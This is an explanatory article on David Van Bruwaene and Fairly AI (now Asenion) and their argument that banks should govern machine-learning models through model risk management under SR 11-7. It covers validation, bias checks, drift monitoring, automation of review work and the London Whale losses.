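# David Van Bruwaene on AI Model Risk Management in Banking and Financial Services

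## Who is David Van Bruwaene, and what is model risk management?

David Van Bruwaene is the co-founder and chief executive of Asenion (known as Fairly AI until about 2025), a Canadian company that sells software for checking and documenting AI systems. He and his company argue that banks already have a good method for controlling machine learning, called model risk management (MRM), which they have applied for years to older kinds of financial model. MRM consists of the policies, people and checks an institution uses to control the harm that a faulty or misused model can do, from the model's design to its retirement.

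The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the standard US text on model risk management until April 2026, when the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. Fairly AI based its case on SR 11-7.

### From cyber-bullying to bank models

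Van Bruwaene came to banking from outside, and his published biographies list no job at a bank or a bank supervisor. His academic background is in cognitive science and philosophy at Cornell University, according to Dataversity's *David Van Bruwaene*, an author biography on a data-management website. He then became chief executive and lead data scientist of VISR, which made software to detect cyber-bullying. SafeToNet, another online-safety firm, later bought VISR. He had experience of building AI products and getting them approved. In a short interview, Made in CA's *David Van Bruwaene*, he said that he had seen a compliance bottleneck in his earlier AI projects, and that automation was the way to address it.

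Fairly AI began in 2015 as a research project across philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, and became a company in April 2020, with headquarters in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, according to Douglas Blakey, who interviewed Van Bruwaene for the trade magazine *Retail Banker International*. When Van Bruwaene and his co-founder, Fion Lee-Madan, spoke to the start-up accelerator Founder Institute, they were still negotiating their first outside funding, and their product was a tool for auditing AI in any part of any organisation. By the time of Blakey's interview, they had narrowed their aim to making Fairly AI the "go to" company for AI model risk management, with financial institutions as its customers.

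The company has since widened its scope again by buying anch.AI, a Stockholm firm that, according to Silicon Canals, Anna Felländer founded in 2018 as a research and consulting think tank. It also took the name Asenion, a reference to Isaac Asimov and his three laws of robotics. The purchase probably took place in 2025. Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, a copy of the announcement on the website of an anch.AI investor, is undated, but the companies said that their research framework began in 2016 and that anch.AI had curated its method for nine years. The new name was in use by 8 May 2026, when EAIGG (2026), the Ethical AI Governance Group, introduced Felländer as a co-founder of Asenion in a press release. The acquisition announcement is mostly about compliance with the EU AI Act, the European Union's AI law, and does not mention banks.

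### His own words and his company's

Van Bruwaene has published little under his own name on this subject. The main piece is *Bias in AI*, an article for the trade magazine KMWorld, which he must have written after April 2021 because he discusses the European Commission's draft AI law of that month. It is the only article on his KMWorld author page, *David Van Bruwaene*. In it, he uses credit scores as an example and recommends documentation and continuous monitoring, both staples of MRM, but he never uses the term "model risk". In the interviews, he also makes some remarks about lending data and regulation.

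The full banking argument is in *The Three Lines of Defense Against Model Risk*, a white paper that Fairly AI published in 2022 and Microsoft hosts. It has no named author. Both entries in its list of publications are by the model risk specialist Jon Hill, and a footnote cites his recorded seminar on the history of model risk. Hill clearly influenced the paper, whoever wrote it. It is therefore good evidence of what the company argued (roughly, that other industries should copy the banks and that machine learning can do much of the checking), but weaker evidence of what Van Bruwaene thinks.

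Van Bruwaene's company, Fairly AI, marketed its software to financial institutions as a way to automate reporting, bias detection and risk assessment. The white paper closes with an email address for readers who want to "learn how the FAIRLY solution can help", and any bank that accepts its argument becomes a likely customer. The argument may still be right, but the company's claims about how much work its software saves need independent support.

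### What counts as a model, and how one goes wrong

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) defined a model as any quantitative method, system or approach that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to "process input data into quantitative estimates". The inputs could be partly or wholly expert judgements, so long as the output was quantitative.

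Take a bank that makes personal loans and scores every applicant by computer. The agencies divided a model into three components, and the scoring model has all of them:

- The input component delivers data and assumptions. Here the data are income, existing debts and missed payments, and one assumption is that next year's borrowers will behave like those of the past five years.
- The processing component turns the inputs into an estimate, say a 3% chance that this applicant will default within twelve months.
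- The reporting component translates the estimate into something a loan officer can use, such as a score or a recommendation to decline.

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on model outputs that are wrong or misused. The agencies named two main sources. One is error in the model itself, which can occur anywhere from design to implementation. A programmer might feed monthly income into a field meant for annual income. Or the developers might have had data only on the bank's past borrowers, who are probably a safer group than current applicants.

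The other source is misuse of a sound model. Suppose the scoring model works well for salaried employees, and the bank starts using it for the self-employed, whose incomes swing from month to month. The model hasn't changed, but the bank can't trust its estimates as much. The same problem can arise without any decision by the bank, when a recession changes how its customers behave. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, also includes misunderstanding of a model's limits and assumptions in this category.

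Model risk grows as a model becomes more complex, its inputs less certain, its use broader and its impact larger. It also accumulates across models. If a bank's mortgage, credit-card and personal-loan models use the same credit-bureau file, an error in that file distorts all three, and a reviewer who looks at each model separately could miss how exposed the bank is.

### What SR 11-7 asked of a bank

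The agencies wanted sound development, independent validation and governance, with effort in proportion to the bank's size and its use of models. A community bank with a few simple models could do much less than a large one.

Development starts with a clear statement of purpose. The developers of the scoring model would write down which loans and applicants it is for, explain its theory and mathematics, and show that their data resemble the bank's borrowers. Then they would test it, including with extreme inputs and under unusual conditions, to find where it stops working.

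The agencies thought that the people who use a model could help catch its mistakes, but they also saw a bias in what users complain about. A head of lending will object quickly when the model turns away good customers, but has little reason to question it when it approves too many people and this quarter's loan volume looks excellent.

That is much of the reason for validation, the set of checks that a model performs as expected and suits its use. Validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the result. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight limits, until they are fixed. SR 11-7 gave validation three core elements.

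To assess **conceptual soundness**, validators review a model's design, the evidence behind it and the choice of variables. One tool is sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly and watching the output. If an extra $100 of annual income moves an applicant's estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model is probably unstable.

**Ongoing monitoring** begins once the model is live. The bank keeps checking that incoming data are complete and accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that the results stay reasonably close to a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's score. It also tracks overrides, cases where a loan officer sets aside the model's recommendation. If overrides are frequent or consistently turn out better than the model's advice, the model likely needs rebuilding.

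**Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare the model's estimates with what happened. The best-known method is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the count would fall between roughly 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. Validators would need to explain a count of 420, which might mean that the developers left out something important. But a recession hits many borrowers together, so the real range is wider, and one bad year does not prove the model wrong. The agencies warned that back-testing results can seldom be interpreted mechanically. Back-testing is also slow, because a twelve-month forecast takes at least twelve months to check, so the agencies asked for early-warning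 measures as well. Missed first payments would be an obvious choice for the scoring model.

A single test can also mislead. The scoring model might rank applicants correctly by risk but put everyone's chance of default at half its true level. The bank would then choose the right borrowers but charge them too little interest. SR 11-7 therefore called for a range of tests, and for a review of every model at least once a year.

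The same principles applied to models the bank bought, and the bank remained responsible for them. If a vendor refused to reveal its code, the agencies expected the bank to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and to monitor the model against the bank's own loan outcomes.

All this depends on governance. The board is accountable for the overall level of model risk, and senior managers run the system day to day. The bank keeps a model inventory that records each model's purpose, restrictions and validation dates, and the people responsible for it. Documentation has to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and where it fails.

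The whole guidance relies on effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive to object to a loan-scoring model if their bonus rises with loan volume, and lacks the competence if they cannot follow the statistics. Influence is perhaps the easiest of the three to fake on an organisation chart. To assess it, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of what validators found.

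### The three lines of defence

Banks usually describe the division of this work as three lines of defence. Applied to the scoring model, the arrangement that Fairly AI set out in its white paper looks like this:

| Line | People | Work on the scoring model | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Developers, the model's owner, loan officers | Define its purpose, build it, test it, use it | Management of the lending business |
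| Second | Validators and model governance staff | Write the policies, validate the model, rate its risk, monitor it, keep the inventory | Usually the chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal audit | Check that the other two lines followed policy and did their work properly | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Auditors check whether the validation took place on schedule, whether the inventory is complete, and whether the validators had the standing and the motive to report bad news, but they do not repeat the validation.

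SR 11-7 never uses the phrase "lines of defence". Fairly AI acknowledged this but held that the document "unambiguously implied" it by treating development, validation and audit separately, which slightly overstates the case. The agencies divided the roles into ownership, controls and compliance, put internal audit over them, and said that banks could assign the responsibilities in several ways. Fairly AI also wrote of a requirement for three independent lines, whereas the agencies asked for "a degree of independence" in validation, to be judged by actions and outcomes. They accepted that developers and users might do some of the validation work best, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks.

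In practice, the boundary between the first and second lines is the awkward one. When the lending business builds a scoring model, the risk department validates it, so developers and validators have different bosses. But risk departments also build models, for example to estimate how much the bank could lose in a market crash, and then both groups answer to the chief risk officer. Fairly AI warned that regulators may not consider this independent enough. It pointed to a common solution, which is to have a chief model risk officer who leads all the validators and reports directly to the chief risk officer. This gives the validators a more senior advocate, though they and the developers still ultimately answer to the same person.

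## Why does he want machine learning managed as model risk, and what checks does he ask for?

According to Fairly AI's white paper, leading institutions began to adopt machine learning widely around 2015, four years after the agencies issued SR 11-7. Developers of older scoring models usually chose the variables and the form of the equation themselves, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rules from past cases, sometimes thousands of rules from hundreds of variables. Fairly AI therefore had to explain why the old guidance should still apply.

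### The argument in steps

Most of the argument comes from the white paper, though Van Bruwaene supports parts of it in his article and interviews.

The case for managing machine learning as model risk starts with what banks use it for. Fairly AI noted that machine-learning models estimate how likely an applicant is to default and how much the bank would then lose, and that they flag fraud and suspected money laundering. Banks already used models for this work. Van Bruwaene made a similar point without banking terms in his interview with Blakey, where he was concerned with decisions that algorithms make "in full or in part" and did not distinguish between techniques.

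Machine learning models can fail in the same two ways as older models, through error and through misuse. If a loan portfolio does badly, Fairly AI wanted the bank to ask whether the model was flawed, its input data were wrong, or someone had used a valid model in the wrong place. The answer determines who is to blame, because the company considered a model's owner responsible for its defects and its user responsible for misapplying it. Van Bruwaene himself writes almost entirely about error, particularly bias.

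Among the extra difficulties of machine learning, Fairly AI listed the lack of a visible link between input and output, doubtful stability when conditions change, the difficulty of finding fair training data, and the models' capacity to absorb many large datasets of unknown origin. It also warned of coincidental correlations, which are patterns in the data with no cause behind them. For example, Van Bruwaene writes in his KMWorld article that if two people in a dataset are over six feet tall and both have poor credit, a model may classify all tall people as bad borrowers.

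Fairly AI concluded that the basic requirements of model risk management still hold and that all three lines of defence have more work to do. In his signed article and printed interviews, Van Bruwaene does not name SR 11-7 or *Guideline E-23*, the model risk guideline of the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers. He also does not discuss generative AI in banks, and a search found no signed statements by him on these subjects elsewhere. He mentions the Federal Reserve and OSFI only as agencies that were collecting opinions on AI.

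The first two steps are hard to dispute, but some of the extra difficulties listed are more convincing than others. Fairly AI counted "nearly all AI/ML models" as black boxes, though a loan officer can read a small decision tree from top to bottom. Instability isn't new, because a recession can make a traditional scorecard unreliable too. The points about data and complexity are stronger. OSFI also considers that more diverse data sources and more complex techniques heighten some aspects of model risk.

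Fairly AI's examples of failures are weaker evidence. In the best known, the 2012 "London Whale" affair, JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on trades and paid another $900 million in fines. But that case involved a conventional risk model, and the bank already had SR 11-7 to follow. Fairly AI also described a large commercial bank whose AI models had learned from data biased against applicants with Hispanic-sounding surnames, but gave no name, date or source.

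### Checks before release

The KMWorld article is about how bias gets into a model and what a business can do about it. Van Bruwaene attributes bias to incomplete data, as with the tall borrowers, and to human prejudice, which he thinks enters through a model's designers and the society that produced its data. His main example is credit scores. Someone whose parents and grandparents had little money to pass on may have a lower score, however carefully they manage their money, so a lender that relies on the score lets differences in family wealth affect its decisions. The two causes need different remedies, because more data would correct the mistake about tall people, but more credit histories would still reproduce the wealth gap.

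His first technical check comes after the model produces results but before it reaches the market. The developers train several copies of the same model on different datasets and compare them to isolate the effect of particular variables. For the loan-scoring model, they might train one copy with postal codes and one without. If approvals in some neighbourhoods jump without postal codes, the developers have to explain why. The model may still use much of the same information even if approvals don't change, because income, employer and surname can carry it.

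He also wants documentation that people of different specialisms and skill levels can understand, so that business owners know what a model does before they use it. This helps prevent misuse as well as error. A head of lending who reads that the developers tested a model only on salaried employees is less likely to use it for the self-employed. But plain prose can explain little of the logic of a model with thousands of learned rules, even if it covers the model's purpose, data and tests.

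He also recommends building diverse development teams, since people from different backgrounds may question different variables. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how much it helps.

The article differs most from model risk management on independence. Van Bruwaene doesn't say who should carry out the analysis, so a company could follow all his advice and still have developers check their own work. Much of SR 11-7 was meant to prevent that. He and his co-founder came closer to asking for independence when they told Founder Institute that a company needs an audit trail for its lawyers and internal risk managers.

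### Who is in the data

In the interview with Blakey, Van Bruwaene proposed "a simple test" of whether a bank has enough data on each legally protected group for its models to be accurate about that group. These groups are defined by race, age, gender, ethnic origin and religion.

He gives no figure for "enough". The following calculation is an illustration and not his. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past loans, 200 of them to members of one group and 9,800 to everyone else, and 5% of the borrowers in each set defaulted. For a default rate *p* among *n* loans, the usual 95% interval is

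*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the 9,800 loans, this gives a range of 4.6% to 5.4%. For the 200 loans to the smaller group, it gives roughly 2% to 8%, so the bank can't tell whether that group is less than half as risky as everyone else or one and a half times as risky. To narrow the range to one percentage point either way, the bank would need about 1,800 loans to that group.

A check on the whole portfolio would miss the problem. If the model predicted a 5% default rate for everyone but the small group's true rate were 10%, the bank would expect only ten extra defaults among its 10,000 loans, and chance alone can move the total by about 43 in either direction. The group's share of the data is also a poor guide, because a dataset can match the population exactly and still contain too few loans to a small group.

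US rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage credit about their race or religion, so many banks would have to guess a borrower's group from a surname and address before they could run his test.

The other check he described to Blakey is for proxies, inputs that correlate with a protected characteristic and may have a discriminatory effect on the output. He mentioned zip codes, whose effect people in certain neighbourhoods already feel. Deleting race from the data does little good if the zip code reveals it. Fairly AI added that machine learning can pick up correlations too subtle for human reviewers, so a bank could examine its inputs one at a time, clear every one, and still have a model that infers ethnicity from a combination. One way to look for this is to train a separate model to predict the protected group from the inputs. If its predictions are accurate,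 the inputs contain information about group membership.

Alongside these remarks, Blakey cited an investigation by the news site The Markup, which found that US lenders in 2019 were more likely to deny mortgages to people of colour than to white people in similar financial circumstances. The finding is a reason to worry about the data a lending model learns from, but it is not evidence that machine learning caused the difference.

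### An accurate model can still be unfair

After finding a proxy, the bank still has to decide whether to keep it. Income, for example, often correlates with ethnicity, but it also bears directly on whether someone can repay a loan. The decision depends on what the bank means by fair, so the bank can't settle it with accuracy checks.

In another invented case, 100 applicants come from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 80 would repay, and in group B 60 would. A perfect model approves only those 140 people. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it meets equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. But it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. To equalize approval rates, the bank could refuse 20 people in group A who would have repaid, or lend to 20 people in group B who would default. Either change would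 make the error rates unequal, so the bank would no longer meet equalized odds.

In *Model bias and governance in healthcare insurance* (2025), the health-data company IQVIA advises insurers to decide which of these measures suits their models and to document why. A bank could do the same, and validators could then check the model against the chosen measure. Fairly AI acknowledged that fairness has no single definition but then used the word to mean "unbiased". It described algorithms that reduce bias by altering the training data, the learning process or the finished predictions, but someone still has to choose which measure of bias to reduce.

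Bias is also hard to fit into the definition of model risk. SR 11-7 described the damage as financial loss, poor decisions and harm to the bank's reputation. An accurate and profitable model that treats a minority badly may cause none of these until somebody notices. Fairly AI brought bias into the framework largely by pointing to fines and bad publicity. Van Bruwaene is also concerned with the people affected by the model's decisions, but model risk management protects them only if the bank chooses to count harm to them or the law requires it to.

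### Data and models from outside the bank

Machine-learning models often use alternative data, such as records of rent or phone payments. Fairly AI said bank examiners were paying special attention to this data. The white paper sets a requirement for each line of defence. Developers must show that they have investigated every alternative data source and attest that it is good enough for the model. Validators must show that they have independently reviewed and challenged the developers' assessment, and internal auditors must show that they have reviewed and challenged the work of both.

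Suppose a bank buys phone-payment records from a data broker. Its developers would ask how the broker collected them and how many applicants they cover. The validators might then find that prepaid customers are missing, and that many of those customers are recent immigrants. This raises the problem of the 200 loans again. Fairly AI seems to have asked more of auditors here than SR 11-7 required, since the agencies mainly wanted auditors to verify that others had done the validation properly.

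These checks are much harder if the bank cannot see inside the model. Fairly AI described a "black box validation paradox" in which reviewers have to judge a vendor's model, but the vendor is reluctant to explain it for fear of giving away intellectual property. The company added that machine-learning models cause similar trouble because they are hard to interpret. It treated secrecy and complexity as much the same problem, but they have different solutions. A bank with enough bargaining power can demand access in the contract, but even with full access to a large neural network, a validator may not be able to work out why it rejected an applicant. Banks often face both obstacles with generative AI. According to Capgemini's *Model Risk Management* (2025), outside vendors develop most of these tools, the code is difficult to obtain, and the decision-making is opaque.

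SR 11-7's fallback is to test the model from the outside. Fairly AI thought that AI made even this far more difficult, but one method in the white paper could help. Developers often build a "challenger" model as a benchmark for the "champion" they intend to use. A bank could score the same 5,000 applicants with the vendor's model and a simple one of its own, then study those on whom the models disagree. This would not show which model was right, or which groups the vendor had left out of the training data. To find out, the bank would have to wait for its own loan results, which build up slowly for small groups.

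### Checks after release

Van Bruwaene wants businesses to monitor every model throughout its life and to check regularly that it stays within their risk guidelines. He tells readers to be "very wary" of any data scientist who claims 100% accuracy. He also suggests asking customers about their experience with the AI. This might reach rejected applicants who know things about their own finances that the model missed. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and Van Bruwaene told Blakey that people are often unaware of patterns across a larger population, so the bank needs statistics as well.

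Lenders commonly use a figure called the population stability index, which appears in neither his article nor the white paper. It compares today's applicants with those the developers expected when they built the model. The bank sorts applicants into bands by score, and adds up the following for all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

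In this example, which again is an illustration and not his, the high-risk band has doubled:

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.24** |

Under a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate shift that the lender should investigate, and a higher index means a major shift that may require a new model. This bank's index of 0.24 is just under the upper limit, but some lenders set that limit at 0.2 and would already treat the shift as major. Small samples can also mislead. With ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone would produce an index of around 0.09.

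The index doesn't show the direction of a shift, so it would also be 0.24 if the shares had moved from 30/30/40 to 50/30/20. It also doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. An advertising campaign might raise the index by attracting riskier customers whom the model still scores accurately. In a recession, the index could stay at zero because the applicants look the same as before, even though twice as many of them default in every band. It would also stay at zero for a model that has discriminated steadily since its first day. To find either failure, the bank would have to examine its decisions and its borrowers' repayments group by group.

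### Does this need a regulator?

Van Bruwaene told Blakey that he had mixed feelings about the need for regulation. He saw a lot of interest among banks in hiring specialist teams to identify and avoid AI bias. But "there is always the profit motive", he said, and the work would get lower priority without a regulatory push. He also thought banks would find guidance useful, given how much they had to do in handling data. He is less ambivalent in KMWorld, where he urges readers to support regulation. He cites an unnamed survey in which 81% of technology leaders who use AI thought government rules would help define and prevent bias.

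His remark about profit conflicts a little with his warning in the same article that bias hurts businesses' return on investment. If it does, the profit motive ought to push banks to get rid of it. Both claims can be true if the losses come late or fall on somebody else. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses the interest but never finds out, and the borrower bears most of the harm. Fairly AI similarly observed that model failures make headlines, but managers get little or no credit for the disasters they prevent. Managers may well spend too little, then, on checks that would pay for themselves. The rules Van Bruwaene supports would also help to sell his software.

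## Can manual review keep up, and can software take over the work?

Machine learning adds to the work of checking models, because banks build more models and retrain them more often. Fairly AI said in a 2022 white paper that the way banks review models had not kept pace. It wrote that practice had "effectively remained unchanged over the last 15 years" and that banks still did much of the work by hand. Its example was inventory attestation, in which the people responsible for each model confirm that its entry in the bank's register is still correct.

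The fifteen years before 2022 include the 2011 release of SR 11-7, which the same white paper describes as "an immediate game-changer". Perhaps Fairly AI meant that the rules had changed while the daily work stayed the same. Treliant, a consultancy, saw more progress. It wrote in March 2024 that most banks' model risk data had become far more extensive and consistent than five years earlier, partly because of automation. But it agreed that relying on human observation was becoming costly and risky as models multiplied, since staff may lack the time or skill to document everything, or may "just have a bad day". Neither company gave figures for the number of models, hours or validators.

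Van Bruwaene himself complains mostly about delay. He told Made in CA that his company helps compliance staff manage their policies so that organisations can "quickly and safely bring AI products to market". Some of that delay is deliberate, because validators need the power to keep bad models out of use. But the days they spend chasing documents and rerunning routine tests are wasted.

Suppose a hypothetical bank has 400 models, reviews each once a year and spends 15 working days on each review. That makes 6,000 days of work a year, enough for about 27 validators. Now suppose half the models use machine learning, developers retrain those every quarter, and every new version gets a full review. The bank then has 1,000 reviews a year and needs about 68 validators. If software took over nine of the 15 days in each review, the bank would need about 27 again.

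Fairly AI expected automation to reduce headcount. In this example it only stops headcount from rising, because the six days of human judgement are needed more often. The bank could also save time without machine learning by fully reviewing only its riskier models and any retrained versions that behave differently from the previous version.

### Six tasks for software

In 2022, Fairly AI listed six parts of validation that it considered ready for automation with machine learning. Language models are much stronger now, so software is limited less by what it can read or calculate than by the information the bank has given it.

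The first item on the list is documentation, which Fairly AI wanted language processing to assess for clarity, completeness and accuracy. Software can check that every required section is present, that the variables in the text match those in the code, and that default rates are consistent across chapters. But it can't tell from the document whether loan officers are using the model for applicants the document excludes. There is also a danger that developers will have one language model write the documentation and validators will have another approve it, leaving a complete file that nobody at the bank has read. A head of validation could check for this by asking the reviewer to explain where the model fails without looking at the file.

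Software is also good at finding faults in **input data**, such as duplicate records and missing values. It is harder for software to judge whether the data suit the model, because the answer may depend on people who aren't in the data. Fairly AI suggested that software might repair data as well as assess it, which seems riskier. Filling in missing incomes with the average makes the file look complete, but if most of those incomes belong to self-employed people, the average may be wrong for them.

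The next task is benchmarking a model's performance and fitness for purpose. Software can build dozens of simple models for comparison and show where the bank's model does worse. A person still has to decide which mistakes matter most for the model's purpose.

Two more tasks are generating accuracy tests and stress tests with extreme inputs. Software can try far more combinations than a person would think of. But accuracy tests have to wait for loan outcomes, and there are none for applicants the bank turned down. Stress tests need inputs that could occur. In Treliant's example, a program looks for the smallest change that would have got a rejected applicant approved. It suggests being 15 years younger, which would make the applicant a minor. Treliant thought generative AI could produce more realistic cases, and knew of at least one bank that was using it to invent borrower profiles for conditions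 as extreme as a pandemic, though the bank can't check how realistic those profiles are until such conditions occur.

The last task is to run the tests and analyse the results. Running them is the easiest part of the list to automate, since an ordinary script can do it. Analysis is harder, partly because automated testing produces many more results. If software runs 2,000 statistical tests on a sound model at the usual 5% significance level, about 100 will fail by chance. Software can group the failures and suggest causes, but a person at the bank has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or send it back, and take responsibility for that decision.

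Treliant had seen more modest uses in banks. One bank used AI to sort models into risk categories before people analysed them. Another firm had generative AI describe each model and then compared the descriptions to find near-duplicates, which sometimes turned out to be two copies of the same spreadsheet. Finding duplicates seems a particularly good use, since it shrinks the inventory and a missed duplicate does little harm. A mistake in the risk category could do more harm, because a dangerous model might get a light review. Treliant named no banks and gave no error rates or hours saved, so its account is evidence that banks were trying these tools in early 2024 but provides little information about how well they worked. Treliant also insisted that "humans must always own model risk management".

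### Using one model to check another

Fairly AI reported that a few institutions were using machine-learning models to validate other machine-learning models, and called this "a clever way to circumvent the black box validation conundrum". Its example was an adversarial model, which searches for cases where another model shows bias.

Adversarial testing works better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the adversary finds two applicants who differ only in surname and get different decisions, a validator can confirm the problem without understanding either model. If it finds nothing, the lending model may be fair, or the adversary may miss the same faults. Two models trained on the same past borrowers have equally little information about people the bank never lent to, so their agreement is weak evidence, however many cases they agree on.

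A model that checks other models also counts as a model under SR 11-7 if the bank relies on its estimates. It then belongs in the inventory, with its own owner and validation. This extra work is probably still worthwhile when one tool checks hundreds of models, but a fault in the tool would affect the review of every one of them.

### From a written policy to a test

Van Bruwaene told Made in CA that his company's "magic sauce" was to connect policies to "verifiable controls that operate at the system level for AI". The OECD's *Fairly AI*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, describes a platform that automates model risk management and applies these controls throughout a model's life, starting in early development. The entry's wording closely follows the company's own, and the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

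A control of this kind is a test with a pass mark. For example, a bank's policy might require staff to notice when the mix of applicants changes. The matching control could calculate the population stability index every month and raise an alert above 0.25. The platform keeps the result as evidence for auditors and shows managers a traffic-light signal. Developers can run the same test while building the model, so they find failures before the validators do. That would remove some of the delay Van Bruwaene complains about without weakening the review.

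According to the catalogue entry, the platform "decreases subjectivity". It does make it harder to grant a favoured model an exception unnoticed. But somebody chose the limit of 0.25, and an index of 0.24 that shows green would show red if the limit were 0.2. A manager who sees only the colour can't tell how much depended on that choice, so validators need to challenge the limits as well as the models.

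### What went wrong with the London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 are a good test of how much automation could achieve, because investigators published so much about them. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested its spare deposits. The office's London traders also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies are likely to repay their debts. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) recount in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* that the traders tripled the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and that it had lost $6.2 billion by December. Regulators imposed $1.02 billion in penalties, somewhat more than the $900 million figure that Fairly AI gave.

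Fairly AI put "a seriously flawed risk model" at the centre of the affair and identified it as the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated, with 99% confidence, how much a portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter to bank regulators. At the end of February 2012, the measure jumped to $6.3 billion, more than 300% higher than seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage", but testified a year later that it had turned out to be accurate.

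The close match with the final loss is partly luck. The $6.3 billion was an estimate for stressed markets, and Levin noted that the losses came in fairly calm ones, so the measure may have been too low. Still, managers had this warning before the disastrous trades of late March and ignored it.

The new model that failed calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. In January, the old VaR model showed the office over both its own limit and the bank's limit for four days in a row. Instead of selling, the office rushed a new model through approval. The office's VaR fell by half on the day the new model took effect, and the traders could keep buying.

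Staff ran the new model on spreadsheets and typed in trading data by hand. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), a post on an investment blog, quotes the bank's task force on the errors that followed. On 10 April, a spreadsheet error left a $400 million loss out of the VaR figure. Colleagues noticed and corrected it, but treated it as a one-off and looked no further. The bank later found a worse mistake in how the spreadsheet calculated relative changes in hazard rates, which measure how likely a company is to default. The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

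Take a rate that rises from 4 to 6. The change is 2 and the average is 5, so the relative change should be

2 / 5 = 40%

The sum is 10, so the spreadsheet gave

2 / 10 = 20%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every change it touched and made the market look half as volatile. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR, but couldn't establish by how much, when it entered the spreadsheet, or whether it affected every instrument. We therefore can't conclude that this one formula explains why the office's VaR fell by half.

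Automation would have helped with some of this. A direct data feed would have removed the typing errors, and a simple test that entered 4 and 6 and checked for 40% would have exposed the error in the formula. But the expected answer has to come from the modeller's written method, because a program that generated its tests from the spreadsheet would have recorded 20% as correct.

A standard back-test might have made matters worse. Patrick Hagan, who built the new model, told investigators that losses should have exceeded the old model's figure on at least five days in 100 but had not done so once in the previous year. Over about 250 trading days, at least 12 breaches would be expected. Software would have flagged the old model as too cautious, which was the traders' complaint. But Senate staff later compared the two models and found the old one much more accurate.

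The bank's reviewers had unanswered questions about the new model when they approved it. Hagan reported to a trader, who told him in January to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result. According to the Senate committee's letter, the OCC later found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had rejected. The OCC judged the review group "not currently able to provide effective challenge". Warnings on a dashboard would have made little difference, because managers were already ignoring the rejections. Software that blocked rejected models from running, and that those managers couldn't switch off, might have made more.

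They had a strong motive to do so, because the bank wanted to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital regulators require. In December 2011, the trading head Javier Martin-Artajo proposed cutting this total by $7 billion through changes to models and by only $2 billion through changes to the office's holdings. Hagan later described the capital calculation as "automatically finding the best results of an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". With better software, he could have searched for those results faster. The case therefore supports Fairly AI on the dangers of manual work, but reviewers with more authority would probably have helped more than better tools.

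### Up to 45% more models?

The company made its boldest numerical claim for its software at the launch of Asenion. In the announcement on Benhamou Global Ventures' website, co-founder Fion Lee-Madan said the software lets companies get "up to 45%" more AI models into production. A footnote attributes the figure to a "Gartner study for GenAI governance" but gives no title or date.

The research firm Gartner (2025) published a 45% figure that June, but nothing confirms that it is the one Lee-Madan meant. In a survey of 432 people in six countries, 45% of leaders at organisations with high AI maturity said their AI projects stayed in production for at least three years, against 20% at organisations with low maturity. If this is the source, it doesn't support the claim, because it measures how long projects last rather than how many get started. Gartner also scored maturity on a range of AI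 capabilities, so the gap can't be credited to governance software.

A second survey is more relevant to what Asenion sells. In November, Gartner (2025) reported that organisations which regularly assess their AI systems were over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI. According to APMdigest, the same survey found that those that invested in outside governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value. But the 360 respondents came from many industries, and companies that already benefit from AI may simply have more money to spend on governing it.

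Even if the 45% figure is accurate, it is an odd measure of success for model risk management, since a bank can put more models into production by checking them less. Having more models in production also gives validators more to monitor. To test whether the platform works, a bank could plant known faults in some retired models and count how many its validators find with and without the software.

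## Do supervisors now apply these rules to machine learning and generative AI?

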